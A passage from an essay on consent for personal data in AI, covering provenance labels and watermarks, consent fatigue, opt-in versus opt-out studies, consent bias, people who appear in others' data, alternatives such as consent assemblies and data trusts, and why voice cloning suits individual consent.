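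Training breaks the connection more thoroughly, since parameters have no labels showing whose data shaped them. Xiang and colleagues tested FHIBE with two face recognition models that other developers had trained on a cleaned-up version of MS-Celeb-1M, the dataset that Microsoft took down in 2019. They had a good reason, which was to find biases in commonly used models, but Microsoft's withdrawal of the dataset had clearly not stopped people from using models trained on it. The IETF proposal to send preferences along with a model would help an honest developer avoid this problem. But anyone who adapts the model could drop the preferences, and removing a person's data from the model is a separate task.

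Watermarks and fingerprints survive copying better than labels do. A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound, and a fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the content and looks up in a register. Either could be used to trace a screenshot back to the original file and its permissions. They are little help with a replica, because it is a new picture or recording with no original to find.

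A program would need a register of faces and voices to recognise a new video of someone who has refused, so Marta would have to hand over biometric data, as with a voice filter. Ren cites a proposal by Awan and Collomosse for cryptographic proofs that could support a claim about whose face a picture shows without disclosing the face data.

Some records will go missing whatever the technique, so it matters what a system does when it finds none. Keller and Thomson take no position. If a missing record counts as permission, anyone can get permission by taking a screenshot, which removes the record. If it counts as refusal, removing the record gains nothing, but nearly every older recording becomes unusable, even for uses that would wrong nobody. The rule could depend on the use. A program might transcribe an unlabelled voicemail for the person who received it but refuse to clone the caller's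 voice until the caller has agreed.

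## Is asking at every stage workable, and what could replace it?

Asking the person whenever a program finds no record of permission works well enough for one voicemail, but the requests multiply across organisations and stages. If a hundred organisations held data about Marta and each asked her separately about collection, training, generation and distribution, she would receive four hundred requests. She could receive more each time someone retrained a model or thought of a new use.

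### More requests than anyone can read

The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls the usual approach "privacy self-management", in which the law gives people rights such as notice and consent, then leaves them to weigh the harms and benefits of each use. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) argues that this cannot give people real control, however well they decide. There are too many organisations to deal with one by one. Many harms arise only when somebody combines data that different organisations gathered over years, so people cannot judge the risk from any single request. They also cannot weigh later uses they don't know about, and individual decisions leave out the harms and benefits to everyone else.

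Asking at each stage would help with uses that are unknown when the data is collected, because an engineer about to train a model can describe it better than a researcher could have two years earlier. But it would make the problem of too many requests much worse.

People already fail to keep up with privacy notices. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) cites a 2008 estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that reading them would take about 201 hours a year. The notices averaged about 2,500 words then, and those of the twenty most-used apps averaged nearly 4,000 by 2018. Omri Ben-Shahar and his team found that simplifying notices had essentially no effect on comprehension, so shorter ones may not help. In a Pew survey, 52% of respondents wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps everything it collects confidential. Even Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years,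 admits he does not know whether to use a smart doorbell.

People who get too many consent requests stop reading and click whatever makes the requests go away, as most visitors do with cookie banners. Because of this consent fatigue, each additional request makes the answers to all the others weaker evidence of what people want. Solove adds that a thoughtless click can be worse than no answer, because the company then has documented consent and may feel entitled to do more with the data.

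### How many people agree

After Meta began training AI on Europeans' public posts in 2025, the privacy group noyb, which campaigns against this training, commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training, according to noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), and 66% did not, according to MLex's *Meta's AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025). People who don't want it may still tolerate it. About 40% remembered a notice from Meta, but 27% had never heard of the plan, and an opt-out doesn't help people who don't know about the training.

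How many people take part depends heavily on whether their silence counts as consent. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna et al., 2023) reviewed 15 studies in which researchers sought to reuse patients' records. On average, 84% of patients agreed when they had to opt in. In the one study that used only an opt-out, 96.8% stayed in. The gap was far wider in the single study that tried both procedures, where researchers wanted to link Australian children's vaccination and hospital records. In that study, 21% of parents asked to opt in did so, while 95.6% of those offered an opt-out let the researchers go ahead. If the two groups of parents were alike, about three-quarters would have been included or excluded depending only on the procedure.

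Website owners also tend to keep the default. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany for signals refusing AI training. The share of sites with such a signal ranged from 0.7% to 3.8% by country. When a web platform switched the refusal on for its customers, 60% to 95% of their sites kept it, but when owners had to switch it on themselves, at most 2.1% did. One shop platform's default accounted for 78% of all Czech refusals. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent", but many owners may not know that the platform has made the choice for them, and the people described on the pages have no part in it.

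### Who goes missing

Geneva's university hospitals mailed 44,819 former inpatients a consent form for the use of their data in research. *REPRESENT* (Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues, 2023) reports that 23% signed, 6% refused and 64% never answered. Among the patients who signed or didn't answer, 29% of French speakers signed, compared with 21% of those who spoke another language the form was available in and 15% of those whose language it wasn't available in. Patients with dementia were also less likely to sign.

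This is consent bias, a systematic difference between the people who agree and the population they come from. Recordings of only the Geneva patients who signed would include fewer foreign accents and fewer people with dementia, so a speech model trained on them would probably work less well for those groups. Bosmani and colleagues did not train a model, so this is an inference from which patients were missing.

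For a simple average, such as a survival rate, the size of the error follows from two things:

error = (1 − r) × (average of those who agreed − average of the others)

where r is the share who agreed. A breast cancer registry in New Zealand required written consent until an ethics review removed the rule, which let researchers compare everyone. About 10% of the women with invasive cancer had not given consent, and they more often had advanced disease. Five-year survival was 83% among the women who had consented and 57% among the others. The formula gives an error of 2.6 percentage points, close to the actual 2.4. With the same difference but a consent rate of 23%, as in Geneva, the error would be 20 points. A model can also do well on average and still fail a small group badly, so a high consent rate is less reassuring for AI than for a survival statistic.

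Some researchers think the bias caused by requiring consent is overstated. *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research* mentions Rothstein and Shoben, who hold that statistical techniques can correct it, though others dispute this. With speech data, for example, an engineer could count each recording from an under-represented group several times. This helps only if the people who consented resemble those who didn't, and it cannot add an accent that nobody recorded.

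Replacing opt-in with opt-out reduces consent bias but does not remove it, according to de Man and colleagues. *The 'DPIA+'* warns that some groups of patients may opt out of secondary uses of their NHS data more often than others. Some may have good reason to opt out. *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them* gives the example of people who risk deportation if their data later leak to immigration authorities. Using their data without asking would make the dataset more representative, but it would put the risk on the people with the most reason to refuse. Before doing that, a hospital should try translating the consent form, asking in person and protecting the data better.

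### Other people in the data

Even a perfect answer from Marta would not cover everyone in her data. Her messages include what her friends wrote, her photographs show other guests at the party, and her genome reveals much about her sister's. *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, a Stanford white paper (King and Meinhardt, 2024), cites shared posts and genetic data as a difficulty for the idea that privacy is personal control. On the waiver account, Marta can give up her own claims but not her sister's.

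Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, explained in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that a user's objection to Meta's AI training does not protect photographs of her on other people's accounts. She has to ask those people to object or to delete the pictures.

Requiring everyone's consent gives each person a veto. If each person in a photograph independently agreed 84% of the time, the average in the opt-in studies, a picture of four people would have everyone's permission only about half the time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50). A developer can blur the faces of those who haven't agreed, but can't remove what a person's genome reveals about their sister. Somebody has to decide whether to use such data when the people it describes disagree or some haven't answered.

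### Who else could decide

| Approach | Who decides | What it protects | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out by default | The company, unless the person objects | People who hear of the use and act in time | Silence counts as agreement |
| Opt-in by default | The person | People who ignore requests | Fatigue, consent bias, too little data |
| Consent assembly | A random sample of the public | Shared interests, including those of people in others' data | A majority accepts what a minority cannot bear |
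| Data trust | Trustees acting for members | Members' bargaining power | Trustees neglect members; outsiders gain nothing |
| Duty of loyalty | The company, under a court's or regulator's eye | Customers, even if they clicked "accept" | The duty is vague and fits strangers poorly |
| Payment | Buyer and seller | The seller's share of the profit | People short of money sell what others would keep |
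| Ban | The legislature | Everyone | It also stops uses that people want |

King and Meinhardt want opt-in to become the default because they think privacy law too readily accepts that companies will collect data. To keep the number of decisions manageable, they propose that governments support intermediaries that exercise people's rights for them. A data trust is a strict form of intermediary whose trustees have a legal duty to act for its members. The trustees could read a speech company's terms and bargain over them for several thousand patients, which Marta could not do alone. She would still have to choose a trust, and she might read its newsletters no more closely than any other notice.

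A consent assembly would decide for a whole population. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, model it on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a question and recommend an answer. A regulator might run the assembly. Organisers would balance the members by age, income and similar characteristics, and perhaps by attitudes to privacy. Members would hear from companies and independent experts, then accept a purpose for using data, reject it or attach conditions. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support.

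In one hypothetical case, a start-up offers to pay several platforms for their users' photographs to train a generative model. The assembly includes people who never used the platforms, since they may appear in the pictures. This addresses the problem of third parties better than any consent form could. The regulator also runs a second assembly for women and racialised people. The first assembly refuses the offer because users could not have foreseen this technology when they agreed to data sharing. The case illustrates how an assembly might decide, but it is not evidence that real assemblies would decide well.

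The 75% threshold can also leave a vote undecided. If 60% of members favour the training, the outcome depends on a default that somebody else chose. Even if 95 people in a group of 100 are happy to let a company imitate their voices, they cannot waive the claims of the other five. Kyi and colleagues recognise that some groups may need to decide separately, but this helps a group with shared concerns more than it helps one person with unusual ones.

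Solove's later proposal, "murky consent", keeps individual consent but would let it give a company only a narrow licence, which a regulator could invalidate. The company would also have four duties: to obtain consent properly, to respect reasonable expectations, to be loyal and to avoid unreasonable risk. Even if Marta clicked "accept" on her broadband provider's terms, the duty of loyalty could stop the provider from using her chats to find customers too desperate to refuse a bad deal. This duty is harder to apply to a company that scraped her posts, since she never entrusted it with anything.

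Paying for data at least makes the exchange visible. Solove worries that a company that has openly bought data will feel freer to exploit it. Payment also protects sellers poorly if they cannot tell what the buyer will be able to infer from it.

Bans require the least attention from people and work best for uses that almost nobody would agree to. Solove thinks regulating every use of data this way would be far too controlling, because some people gladly exchange data for discounts or free services. A ban on all voice cloning would stop many frauds, but it would also take away devices that let patients speak in their own voices.

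### What only asking can do

Most of these substitutes limit what others may do to Marta but do not give her a say. A loyal company or an assembly might make the choice she would have made, but someone else would still have decided what to do with her voice. If consent matters partly because nobody should be under another's arbitrary control, good decisions by other people do not fully replace it.

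Asking for consent only a few times, where most is at stake, would fit Solove's own advice. In a summary of the 2013 article, Solove recommends recognising that people can manage their privacy only selectively and shifting the law's attention towards later uses of data. People can still be notified where nobody asks for their consent. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, defends notices even without consent, arguing that anyone who wants people to have more control should not discard a flawed way of giving it to them.

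Requests to make a replica are few enough that people can read each one. Marta can take ten minutes to decide whether a company may generate speech in her voice, even though she cannot spend 201 hours a year reading privacy notices.

### Web text and a cloned voice

A general language model learns from text by millions of people, many of whom the developer cannot identify. Much of the text also mentions other people. If the developer used only text whose authors had replied to a request, it would lose most of the material, and what remained would come mainly from the kind of people who answer requests. Each author's influence on the model is usually tiny, and the main danger to any one of them is that the model memorises something private. Rules that bind the developer, whatever each author does, address this danger better than asking each author. The developer can leave out private messages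 and sensitive sites, strip contact details, test for memorisation and honour refusals.

Honouring refusals appears to have little effect on model performance so far. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found that respecting websites' opt-outs caused almost no loss of general knowledge in models with 1.5 billion parameters, though excluding major publishers made them worse in specialised fields such as biomedical research. These were small models, and the result reflects how few sites had opted out by January 2025. It can't be used to predict how much performance models would lose under an opt-in rule. Lawenda found that popular sites refuse 3.6 to 13 times as often as others, so the loss could grow if more popular sites refuse.

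Most objections to asking don't apply to voice cloning. The company needs one particular person's voice and usually has a recording of her, so it can require her to record a statement of consent before it makes the clone. Consent bias doesn't matter because cloning a voice doesn't require a representative sample. The clone also doesn't expose information about her friends or relatives, as her messages or genome could. The possible harm is large, and it falls on the person being asked.

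Asking once may still not be enough. When the company asks, it should name the kinds of speech it wants, and it should ask again before adding another kind. It does not need to ask about every sentence. If the clone runs only in Marta's own speech device, she chooses each sentence as she types it.
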